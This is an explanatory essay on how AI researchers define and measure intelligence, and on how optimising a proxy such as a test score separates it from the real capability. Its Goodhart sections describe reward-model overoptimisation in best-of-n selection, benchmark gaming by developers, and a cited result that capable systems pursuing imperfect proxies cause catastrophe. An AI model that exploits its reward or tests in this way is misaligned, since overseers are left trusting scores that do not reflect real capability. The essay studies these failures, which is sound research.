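# Definitions of Intelligence in AI: Correlates, Cores and the Risk of Optimising the Definition

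## What a definition of intelligence does, and how a correlate differs from a core

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use definitions of intelligence to decide what to build, and then to judge whether they have built it. A definition may be a sentence, a test with a pass mark or a mathematical formula, as long as it fixes what a project will count as intelligent. No definition is generally accepted.

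Definitions of intelligence go wrong partly because they start from people, whose abilities tend to go together. A person who reasons well usually also learns quickly, knows many words and passes exams. A definition can pick out one of these abilities (a correlate) and miss the underlying capability that produces them (the core). This mistake does little harm when the definition is applied to people, because someone who has the correlate usually has the core as well. But a machine can have the correlate alone, so a project that optimises for its definition may raise its scores without raising the intended capability. The widening gap between scores and capability is called definition drift.

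A definition of "man" once failed in just this way. Diogenes Laertius, in *Lives of the Philosophers*, tells how Plato won applause by defining man as a featherless animal with two feet. Diogenes the Cynic plucked a fowl, carried it into the lecture room and announced, "Here is Plato's man." Someone then added "having broad nails" to the definition. (The definition itself comes from Plato's dialogue *Statesman*, according to *A Joke in Diogenes Laertius* (2007).)

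Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped probably sorted the animals of Athens quite well before Diogenes plucked a chicken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. Plato's definition came close to the weaker standard and failed the stronger, and Diogenes quickly turned a possible counterexample into an actual one by targeting the wording. Adding "with broad nails" excludes the chicken but repeats the mistake, because flat nails also just happen to accompany being human and explain nothing about what humans do.

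### Four things that people call a definition

The philosopher Norman Swartz (1997) lists seven kinds of definition in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*. Four matter for intelligence, and people arguing about AI often shift between them.

A dictionary describes how people ordinarily use a word. The American Heritage Dictionary defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", which is a good entry if English speakers do use the word that way. But it may not help decide hard cases, since speakers have had little practice applying the word to machines.

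A stipulation gives a word a meaning that doesn't have to match earlier use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "raimex", an invented word for any rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are then rational by definition, but it doesn't follow that any exist. Nobody can refute a stipulation, but stipulating a new meaning for an old word is dangerous because readers will still understand it in the old sense.

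An operational definition identifies a concept with the result of a stated measuring procedure. The psychologist Edwin Boring gave a famous example in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923): "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow, wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, and offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed them to extend it. Intelligence testing was then a public controversy, though Boring wrote his article before the journalist Walter Lippmann's series on it appeared. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), Lippmann warned that numerical results make a test look like a foot rule or a pair of scales, although length and weight are qualities that people have learned to isolate in soldiers and bricks alike.

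Boring did not keep to his operational definition either. Different tests gave correlated scores, so he inferred a "common factor" behind them, and he compared intelligence to power in physics: a special ability is a machine, and intelligence is the power that drives it. This is a hypothesis about what causes the scores, which strict operationalism does not allow. If intelligence is simply the test result, no intelligence test can be a bad one, and a machine that scores highly because it has the answer key is highly intelligent.

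A chemist defines a substance by identifying the underlying cause of its properties. This kind of definition can be wrong in a way that a stipulation cannot, and it can correct ordinary usage, which a dictionary may only record. It is doubtful that anyone can yet define intelligence this way, but the chemical definition of gold shows what such a definition would look like.

### Gold, and the causal claim behind "core"

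In the seventeenth century, John Locke distinguished two meanings of the essence of gold. The nominal essence is the idea to which people attach the name: "a Body yellow, of a certain weight, malleable, fusible, and fixed" (fixed meaning, roughly, that fire does not drive it off). The real essence is the constitution of the metal's invisibly small parts, on which its colour, weight and other properties depend. Locke had no way to find out what that constitution was. Chemists now know that gold is the element with 79 protons in each nucleus.

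The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam concluded from cases like this that a term such as "water" or "gold" refers to a kind of stuff that people have met in samples, and that scientists can later discover what makes it that kind. People who had never heard of H2O were talking about H2O when they talked about water. The familiar surface features helped them find it but didn't make it water.

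Atomic number belongs in the definition of gold because changing it changes the metal's other properties. Adding a proton to a gold nucleus makes it mercury, which has a different colour, density and melting point and is a silvery liquid at room temperature. Gilding a lump of lead turns it yellow but doesn't make it gold. Gold can also lack its usual colour, since gold particles fine enough to colour glass look red.

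The distinction between a core and a correlate of intelligence is causal. The core is the underlying capability, or set of capabilities, that causes success across many different tasks. Improving it improves performance widely, including on tasks that nobody prepared for. A correlate is a performance or trait that usually accompanies the core in people but can exist without it. Quick and accurate arithmetic is a correlate, because an engineer can build a pocket calculator that does it without improving any other ability.

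Working to improve a performance can also build the capability behind it. A pupil who studies hard for a mathematics exam may learn mathematics, so that the score and the capability rise together. Likewise, when a machine passes a test that people had taken as a mark of intelligence, its builders may have given it the capability or found a way to pass without it, and we cannot tell which from the pass alone.

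Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out a limit to the analogy with gold. Intelligence is invisible and intangible, and researchers still dispute how it shows itself in the physical world, so there is no agreed sample to test in a laboratory. Chen concludes that, since there is no clear-cut right answer, one should ask whether a definition is satisfactory for science, and more so than its rivals. There may be no right answer about what the word means, but whether some common capability lies behind a given range of successes is an empirical question that does have an answer.

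### How psychologists check what a test measures

Psychologists had the same difficulty with their tests. An employer who uses a block-manipulation test to predict job performance needs only a correlation between the two. Someone who says the test measures intelligence claims more, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out how one might defend that claim. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute its users say it measures, and the question arises whenever no agreed operation defines the attribute.

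Cronbach and Meehl infer what a test measures from a pattern of results. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a tester tells them they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of who is tense, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The scores now seem to reflect anxiety rather than ambition. A nomological network is their term for the system of laws that connects an attribute to other attributes and to observations. They held that learning what anxiety is just means filling in more of this network.

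They applied the idea to intelligence in a made-up example. A tester starts with seven subtests: vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, similarities, reaction time, bisecting a line, and telling two nearby touches on the skin apart. Only the first four correlate with one another. The tester decides that intelligence is the "manipulation of words", and some evidence supports this, since people who score badly also express themselves poorly and misread complex directions. Then a test that uses patterned blocks, with instructions given in mime, turns out to share the same common factor strongly, which shows that the definition described the first four tests but missed what they had in common.

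A test can also come to deserve more trust than the judgements that first supported it. People once checked thermometers against their own sense of hot and cold, but nobody would now correct a thermometer by touch. Alfred Binet's scale, an early intelligence test for children, first gained acceptance because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions. Cronbach and Meehl observed in 1955 that if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would keep the score and look for whatever was distorting the teachers' judgement or the child's schoolwork. This counts in favour of written definitions, because an intuition that a high-scoring machine "isn't really intelligent" might be what needs correcting.

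Validity also comes in degrees, which Cronbach and Meehl estimated by squaring correlations. If a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetical knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If it correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that does call for creativity, then perhaps 36 per cent or more is relevant. The true share would lie somewhere between 36 and 84 per cent. (Boring had read a correlation of 60 per cent as "60 percent of intelligence"; squared, it comes to 36.)

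Interventions provide the most useful evidence for telling a core from a correlate, and coaching is the plainest example. Cronbach and Meehl, following the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen, argued that a test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching that raises a pupil's score also improves the pupil's intellectual work in school. If only the score rises, the test has poor validity for that purpose. Coaching that improves both has changed something that many performances depend on, rather than only performance on the test.

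In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued for a simpler and stricter standard, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Correlation alone is not enough. Children's heights correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age, but measuring height is not a valid test of vocabulary, because learning words doesn't make children taller.

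Their condition implies that the same test can be valid for one population and invalid for another. Applying this to AI is an inference from the definition, which they did not write with language models in mind. Differences in reasoning may cause most of the differences in score among pupils who have never seen the questions, but among programs trained on text that included the answers, the main cause may be differences in memorised text. Decades of validation on people therefore do not by themselves show that a test is valid for machines.

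Under the causal standard, no test of intelligence is valid if the word "intelligence" doesn't refer to a single attribute, however well the scores predict other things. Nobody can directly observe an attribute causing test scores, so a researcher who accepts Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity still needs something like Cronbach and Meehl's patterns and interventions to find out whether a test is valid.

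### Pointing at a capability before defining it

People can talk about a cause before they know what it is. In Kripke's example, they could introduce "Jack the Ripper" as the name of whoever committed certain murders. The description fixes whom the name refers to but leaves almost everything about him to be discovered.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI researchers who argue that machines smarter than humans could wipe out humanity, note in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* that humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years, while chimpanzees won none. They argue that something about human brains explains the difference, and that we can label it "intelligence" before we understand it well, much as people made and feared fire long before they understood combustion.

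Yudkowsky also emphasises learning. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, whereas humans learn to build both, and then learn relativity, for which evolution cannot have prepared them. For the same reason, he thinks comparing humans with chimpanzees is more informative than comparing people with each other. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane needs to know how birds stay up at all, but not why one pigeon turns more tightly than another.

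This is a good way to resist the view that the whole subject is a quarrel about words, but it has weaknesses as a guide to a core. Pointing works when it picks out one thing, and many things separate a chemistry laureate from a chimpanzee, including language, writing, schools, laboratories and several thousand years of other people's results. Humans with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without any chemistry, so whatever makes the difference may be a bundle of things, only some of which are in the head. Pointing also provides no measure for deciding which of two programs is more intelligent.

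Yudkowsky and Soares take what they call the easy route and use the word "intelligence" for the capabilities themselves, leaving aside the internal processes behind them. They are concerned with consequences. If a machine does world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists, its effects will be enormous whether or not someone insists that it is "not truly intelligent". That seems right when the question is about the performance itself. The difference between a core and a correlate begins to matter when someone sees a machine do one task and concludes that it could do another.

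### The range of existing definitions

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered some seventy definitions: eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from AI researchers. They thought that many of these definitions make the same point in different words.

The psychologists' definitions vary widely. Binet named judgement, or good sense. Lewis Terman, who also worked on intelligence tests, chose "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and Herbert Woodrow chose "the capacity to acquire capacity". V. A. C. Henmon included both the capacity for knowledge and knowledge already possessed. Howard Gardner defined an intelligence as an ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values, so what counts as an intelligence depends partly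 on the culture. Hans Eysenck distinguished three senses of the word. Intelligence A is the biological substrate of mental ability, B is its expression in everyday behaviour, and C is the level of performance on tests. Using these terms helps avoid calling a machine intelligent on the basis of C while letting the audience assume A or B.

AI researchers tend to define intelligence by results. The word "goal" appears in nine of their eighteen definitions and in two of the psychologists' thirty-five. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems". Others added a condition on how the success comes about. Ray Kurzweil required the optimal use of limited resources, including time; Pei Wang required adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources; and Roger Schank held that intelligence "means getting better over time".

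Legg and Hutter drew three recurring features from the whole set of definitions: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They summarised intelligence as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treated learning and understanding as implicit in this ability, reasoning that an agent needs both to succeed across so many environments.

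The definitions do overlap, at least for people, in whom solving hard problems, knowing a lot and improving with practice tend to go together. But they can disagree about machines. A program that solves difficult equations but never changes satisfies Minsky's definition and fails Schank's. A system stocked with facts that can learn nothing more does well on half of Henmon's definition but has none of Woodrow's capacity to acquire capacity. Two definitions that would rank a class of schoolchildren in nearly the same order can rank two programs in opposite orders, so the choice between them affects what a project builds.

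### Who can optimise a definition

Researchers optimise for the accepted test when they choose designs, keeping the approaches that score well and dropping the others. After some years, a field may consist mainly of methods that suit the test, even if no one cheats.

A training process does it faster, by automatically and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside a system to improve a measured score. Any change that improves the score will do, whether it builds a general capability or a shortcut that works only on the material in use. The process has no information about what the people who wrote the measure intended. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target, applies to both researchers and training processes.

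People can optimise the choice of definition without changing the machine. Given seventy definitions, a company can adopt one that its product already meets. Journalists make a similar choice when they report a program's results on IQ tests or college entrance exams. Chen blames this habit for misleading the public, since it ignores the differences between humans and machines. Critics can also choose a definition to suit their conclusion. Whoever added broad nails to Plato's definition of man was right to exclude the plucked chicken, but a person determined never to call a machine intelligent could go on adding requirements forever. A fair revision names, before the next test, something that the core ought to make possible and that the machine still cannot do.

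## How optimising a proxy separates it from the capability

A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of the thing they care about, such as exam marks in place of knowledge. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) attributes the broader version of Goodhart's law, about measures that become targets, to a later rewording by Keith Hoskin, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised in 1997.

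Goodhart's law predicts that a proxy and a goal will diverge but doesn't explain how. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways this happens, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate at once.

Suppose that a system's test score is S = C + X, where C is its core capability and X is skill specific to the test, such as familiarity with the question types. Assume that C and X are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, so its average is 0 and about two thirds of systems fall within 1 of that average.

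### Choosing the highest scorer

Developers train 1,000 candidate systems and keep the one with the highest S, which is about 4.6 on average. Because C and X vary equally, each contributes half of that on average, so the winner's C is only about 2.3. If the developers could measure C directly, they would select a candidate with a C of about 3.2.

This is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for whatever else raises the score. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players on height alone, and suggests that this is the easiest form to correct, by using Bayes' theorem to discount the proxy. Someone who knows how S is made up can halve the winner's score and correctly expect a core of 2.3. This improves the estimate but not the choice, because halving everyone's score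 leaves the same candidate on top.

According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), if ρ is the correlation between score and capability, a share ρ² of any gain from selection is real and the remaining 1 − ρ² is gaming. In the example, ρ is about 0.71, so ρ² is about one half. Harder selection doesn't change that ratio. The best of a million candidates would score about 6.9, with a core of about 3.4. The gap between score and core grows, but the developers still get better systems.

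Extremal Goodhart is harder to correct for, because the relationship between proxy and goal holds only within the range where people observed it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Memory for digits has a similar problem as a proxy for intelligence. People who can repeat longer strings of digits tend to do better on other mental tests, and most adults manage about seven. A laptop can repeat a million, and we can't tell from the human data what a score of a million means.

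### Buying a higher score

Developers change their systems as well as choosing among them. Suppose raising X by one point takes 1 unit of effort, and raising the core, C, by one point takes 5. A developer who has 10 units of effort and cares only about the score will put all of them into X, which raises the score by 10 and leaves the core unchanged. Putting the same effort into the core would have raised both by 2, but anyone who sees only scores would think the developer had made a fifth of the progress.

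Causal Goodhart is the error of expecting a correlation between a proxy and a capability to survive an intervention on the proxy. Children who learn quickly pick up many words, so a vocabulary test score is some evidence of how well they learn. Memorising the words on the test raises the score without improving the ability to learn. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher trains students in test-taking, a skill that had helped them on two different tests. The students then differ less in that skill, so their scores on the two tests correlate less.

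The same thing can happen with a reward model, a program trained on human judgements to score a language model's answers. In a hypothetical case from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both good and long, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. A developer who pursues X when the tester meant to reward C is in the same position as the breeders. AI companies have a motive to do this because they advertise benchmark results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist,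 said the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. It is unclear how common such gaming is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading companies publicise with estimates from benchmarks they don't, and found no statistically significant sign of gaming.

### A short program with a near-average IQ

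*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) shows that a program can pass IQ tests with only about 960 lines of code. The program searches each typed question for keywords to decide what type it is. The words "which" and "number", for example, suggest a number series. The program then checks whether the numbers fit a pattern that test-writers favour, such as a constant step, a constant ratio or a Fibonacci series (in which each number is the sum of the previous two), and calculates the next term. If the question asks for letters that finish one word and begin another, the program works through a word list until it finds letters that fit.

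Sanghi and Dowe tried their computer program on twelve IQ tests. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by Hans Eysenck and 108 on a ninth, but only 84, 60 and 59 on the other three. The average was 96.27, close to the human average of about 100.

That average overstates the program's ability. Someone had to retype most of the questions in a form it could read, for instance changing "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt". It had no method for many of the common question types that Sanghi and Dowe list, including number matrices, comparisons, codes and odd-one-out questions. When they couldn't put a question to the program, as with a picture puzzle, they gave it the average mark for guessing, which is 1/n for a question with n possible answers. Two thirds of the tests were Eysenck's, and on the other four the program averaged about 78.

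Sanghi and Dowe wrote that one could either ascribe intelligence to the program or conclude that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one takes little more than a list of questions with known answers. They contrasted IQ tests with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge converses with a hidden machine and can follow up on what it says. The details of the program support the second interpretation. Sanghi and Dowe expected it to fail a test with unfamiliar types of question, most of which a person would at least understand.

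Here the proxy separates from the capability by a causal route. In people, skill at continuing number series comes at least partly from a broader ability to reason, but Sanghi and Dowe wrote the skill directly into their program. In terms of the example, they raised X and left C at zero. They published how the program worked and what it couldn't do, so they were not adversaries, but a company that sold the same program as an intelligent machine would have been.

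In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed that a computer should take a real IQ test, and doubted that anyone would accept the challenge soon. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernandez Orallo, 2012) replied that the elementary program of 2003 had already taken one. But Detterman had offered to develop a "unique battery" of tests, and a program that relies on recognising familiar question types would probably have done badly on those.

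### When the highest scores stop carrying information

In the first example, selecting harder kept improving the core. That result depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A normal distribution has light tails, so values far from the average hardly ever occur. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Test-specific skill might be heavy-tailed if practice usually helps a little but an occasional system has seen the answers or found a bug in the marking.

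Suppose that C stays as it was, but the chance that X exceeds x falls off as 1/x³ for x above 1. Across all candidates, the correlation between the score and the core rises slightly, from 0.71 to 0.76. But the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 14 and has a core of only about 0.4, and the best of a million scores about 135 and has a core of about 0.04, which is almost average. This happens because an extremely high score is much more likely to come from an extremely large X than from an extremely large C.

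Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved the general result that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal value among those who pass a threshold on the proxy returns to the average for everyone as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value rises without limit as the threshold does.

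El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. When they combined a bounded goal with a heavy-tailed error, optimisation improved the goal at first, but the goal then fell back to its starting level. Their rough rule for such errors is that, with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. A developer who keeps the best of 1,000 training runs is selecting the top 0.1 per cent, and few tests correlate that well with their target. But if the goal and the error are both heavy-tailed and the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the top.

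Most tests have a maximum score, which limits how much any single trick can add. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded measure prevents the catastrophic case. But the bound doesn't restore the lost information, because a weak system with the answer key and a strong system without it may both score 100 per cent.

These results mostly assume that C and X are independent, which may not hold in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption for normal distributions and found that selecting on the proxy still raises the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error. Otherwise, selection can lower the goal even with light tails. For example, if C has a variance of 1, X has a variance of 4 and they correlate at −0.75, perhaps because teams that work on test tricks neglect everything else, then each extra point of score predicts a core that is lower by a quarter of a point. Majka and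 El-Mhamdi also studied a case where errors are heavy-tailed and large errors tend to accompany a poor goal, and found that optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum.

Kwa and colleagues also give a case in which the proxy fails even though its error, X, averages zero at every level of the goal. X is unpredictable for candidates with a core between −1 and 1, and zero for everyone else. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the first group, so a high enough cutoff selects almost no one with a core much above 1.

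### Measuring the turning point

Researchers can use reward models to observe how a proxy and a goal diverge. In a common procedure called best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Researchers can then check the chosen answers against a more trustworthy "gold" measure as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to an auction, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

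They proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. It may rise and then fall, the pattern people usually mean when they cite Goodhart's law, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. So best-of-n selection on an imperfect measure doesn't have to end in decline.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) found two of these patterns in one experiment. When a learned model chose among candidate answers, its scores kept rising, but true quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then collapsed to 0.10 at 2,048. When the choice was based on an execution check, which tests answers by running them, true quality rose steadily to 0.83. The better proxy could therefore be optimised much further without reducing true quality. Combining several imperfect reward models helps less. Earlier work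 reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that this reduces the decline but does not eliminate it.

Heavy tails may not cause the decline. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores from two openly available reward models and found them consistent with light tails, and roughly normal on text written by a language model. Quality still declined in the 2022 scaling-law experiments, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the goal, and that whatever earns an undeserved high score may also be something people dislike. If that is right, the simple model makes optimisation look safer than it is by assuming that errors are independent.

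When quality rises and then falls, the obvious remedy is to stop near the peak. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that finds the peak, but it needs some examples with known true quality. The two gauges in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on models trained for legal reasoning, need them too. The first gauge is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training, which should stay near 1 and drifts towards 0 or below when the proxy fails. It can give false alarms in cases that Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign", where the correlation among top scorers falls to zero while the goal keeps improving. The original example with two normal distributions is one of these. The second gauge avoids this problem by comparing how much each reward has gained since training began.

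Limiting optimisation can work even when nobody knows where the peak is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows, in a theorem it calls Goldilocks' law, that a proxy with only limited information about the true goal can still improve on present performance if the system pursuing it is weak enough. In the same model, a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe unless the proxy is astronomically detailed.

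### When the core is the cheapest way to score

Optimising a proxy is most useful when the easiest way to raise it is to build the capability. In the example, a point of X took fewer units than a point of C, so the developer spent only on X. If a point of C took less than 1 unit, the same self-interested developer would spend only on C. Easy tricks can also run out. Suppose the first 5 points of X take 1 unit each and further points take 10. The developer then spends 5 units on tricks and the other 5 on the core, which rises by 1. A test that early developers gamed may therefore reward real improvement later.

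Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when an evaluator can design scoring that rewards effort on the capability over gaming the proxy. In their main example, a student is marked on a test and homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Studying is not the fastest way to raise either mark alone, but matching an hour of it would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying. A teacher who weights the two marks evenly enough can therefore make studying the best use of the student's time.

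Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved the converse. If the student can replace study with other activities that raise every mark at least as much for less effort, then no grading scheme that rewards higher marks will get the student to study. The same is true of the developer with a single test, where tricks take a fifth as much effort as the core. Changing the pass mark or rescaling the score would make no difference. They also see little value in keeping the rules secret, since people can work them out from the decisions.

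Adding tests can help where changing the grading scheme cannot. Suppose the developer faces ten tests, each with its own tricks that add 1 point per unit of effort, and that improving the core raises the score on all ten. Ten units of effort on tricks then add 10 points in total, while ten units on the core add 2 points to every test, or 20 in total. Working on the core adds more points than tricks whenever there are more than five tests.

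*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would cost to improve small language models on individual benchmark questions. For half of the questions, the cheapest method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. For a third, it was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and for 14 per cent it was more pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The paper concludes that a plain average over all questions steers companies towards whatever fine-tuning can improve. Those improvements may still be general, because example answers can teach a model something general. The study priced gains on each question separately, and telling C from X would also require knowing how far each gain carried over to other tasks.

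The calculation with ten tests assumes that a trick for raising the score on one test doesn't help on the others. That assumption easily fails. Sanghi and Dowe's program took twelve IQ tests, and because the same kinds of question recur from one test to the next, its few hundred lines of code could earn marks on many of them.

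## What early AI took as the mark of intelligence: problem solving, chess and conversation

With no benchmarks to optimise, the researchers who founded AI in the 1950s chose tasks that seemed to require intelligence in people. They built machines to do these tasks and hoped that whatever made the machines succeed would also explain how people did. Their most influential choices were solving logic problems, playing chess and holding a conversation.

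Choosing a task as the mark of intelligence already requires some idea of what intelligence is. Millar (1971), in *On Defining the Intelligence of Behaviour and Machines*, complained that people pick out "intellectual tasks" either by subjective human standards or by appealing to intelligence itself, which is circular. Chess seemed intellectual in a way that recognising a friend's face did not, probably because most people find chess harder.

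Allen Newell, who co-wrote several of the first AI programs, later described two ways to tell the field's history: as a "geography" of the tasks that programs have managed to perform, or as a "physiology" of the functions that an intelligent system needs, such as representing a problem, recognising things and acquiring knowledge. Newell (1983) wrote in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* that any intellectual work of sufficient scope requires all of these functions. The early marks of intelligence were flawed because a program could succeed at the chosen tasks with very few of them.

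### The Logic Theorist

In 1955 Newell set out with the social scientist Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw to write a program that could prove theorems. They started with geometry and switched to logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logical axioms. Their program, the Logic Theorist, produced its first proof on 9 August 1956, as Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) recount in *In Pursuit of Mind*.

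Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wrote in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that problem solving had seemed "mysterious" because nobody understood how a sequence of simple processes could solve a complex problem. A program that solved logic problems this way would remove the mystery. They therefore treated its proofs as evidence about the mechanism that produced them, and compared the program's behaviour with what psychologists had observed in people.

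The Logic Theorist mostly works backwards from the statement it has to prove, using four methods. In substitution, it looks for a known theorem that becomes the target when the program swaps in other variables. In detachment, it looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies the target" and then tries to prove A. The two chaining methods use an intermediate statement b to prove that a implies c. In one, the program finds a theorem that a implies b and tries to prove that b implies c. In the other, it finds a theorem that b implies c and tries to prove that a implies b.

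When the target is "p implies p", substitution fails because the program finds no stored theorem similar enough. Detachment finds "p implies (p implies p)", but the program would then have to prove p, which is hopeless because p could be any statement. Chaining then finds the theorem "p implies (p or p)", which leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove. This is an axiom, so the proof is complete.

Newell and colleagues gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter, in order, and let it store each one it proved. It proved 38, about half of those in under a minute each. Using a rough test of similarity, it tried substitutions in only about a tenth of the stored theorems. The main exhaustive procedure they had devised as an alternative would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

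The program's results depended heavily on which theorems were already in memory. With the earlier theorems stored, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds, but with only the axioms it failed. When the researchers added a single earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. They saw this as a similarity to people, who also do better when problems come in a helpful order. Stored theorems could also slow the program down. It took 45 minutes to prove Theorem 2.48 with all the earlier theorems in memory, because it explored so many dead ends, but about 15 minutes with only the axioms and one well-chosen theorem.

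Newell and colleagues knew the standard objection that two systems can do the same thing by different processes. They replied that nobody had specified any other program that could handle such problems, apart from exhaustive searches that would never finish. This was true for only a few years. By 1960 the logician Hao Wang had written a program that proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in a few minutes of computing. Its systematic procedure was not designed to imitate people, so the result showed that proving these theorems did not require human-like search.

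Laird and Rosenbloom note that the Logic Theorist's methods and knowledge were also all specific to logic. Its creators described it as mainly a "performance program", with few ways of learning and no way of forming new concepts.

### The General Problem Solver

The next step was a program that could work on many kinds of problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon began the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, after comparing the Logic Theorist with recordings of people thinking aloud as they worked. People seemed to choose each step by judging how far it would take them towards the goal. GPS chose its steps in the same way, using a method called means-ends analysis.

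Laird and Rosenbloom explain it with a journey. A person at a university in Pittsburgh wants to reach an office in Menlo Park, California. The program does the following:

1. It compares the current situation with the goal and finds the most important difference, here a distance of more than 2,000 miles.
2. It looks for an action that reduces that kind of difference, and finds "take a flight".
3. It tries to apply the action. The person can't board a plane, because they are not at the airport and have no ticket.
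4. It makes each obstacle a smaller problem and starts again from the first step, so that "get to the airport" might lead to "take a cab".
5. It carries on until no differences remain.

Because the method itself contains nothing specific to planes or logic, the same program could work on a variety of problems once someone had described them to it. Newell called GPS the first program with "pretensions to generality". In *The Problems with Problem Solving*, Ohlsson (2012) judges that GPS was the nearest thing to a working artificial intelligence that anyone had seen when UNESCO held the first international conference on information processing in 1959.

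Ohlsson nonetheless considers GPS a failure as a general theory of how people solve problems. In step 2, the program looks up the difference in a table that lists which actions reduce which differences. Someone had to build a new table for each type of task. Learning from experience cannot explain where people get their tables, because the theory was supposed to cover problems they have no experience with.

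A programmer also had to formulate the problem. In the travel example, the programmer decided that location, money and tickets matter and that the colour of the traveller's coat does not. Laird and Rosenbloom describe choosing what to include as a key insight in solving any problem, and GPS never made that choice. Much of the intelligence in its solutions therefore came from the person who had formulated the problems.

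People also do not always solve problems as GPS did. In one classic puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. The psychologist James Greeno found in 1974 that people solve a version of this puzzle in short runs of forward moves rather than by building up a stack of subgoals. Meanwhile, other researchers were reproducing human experts' performance by giving programs the experts' specific knowledge, with little attention to general principles.

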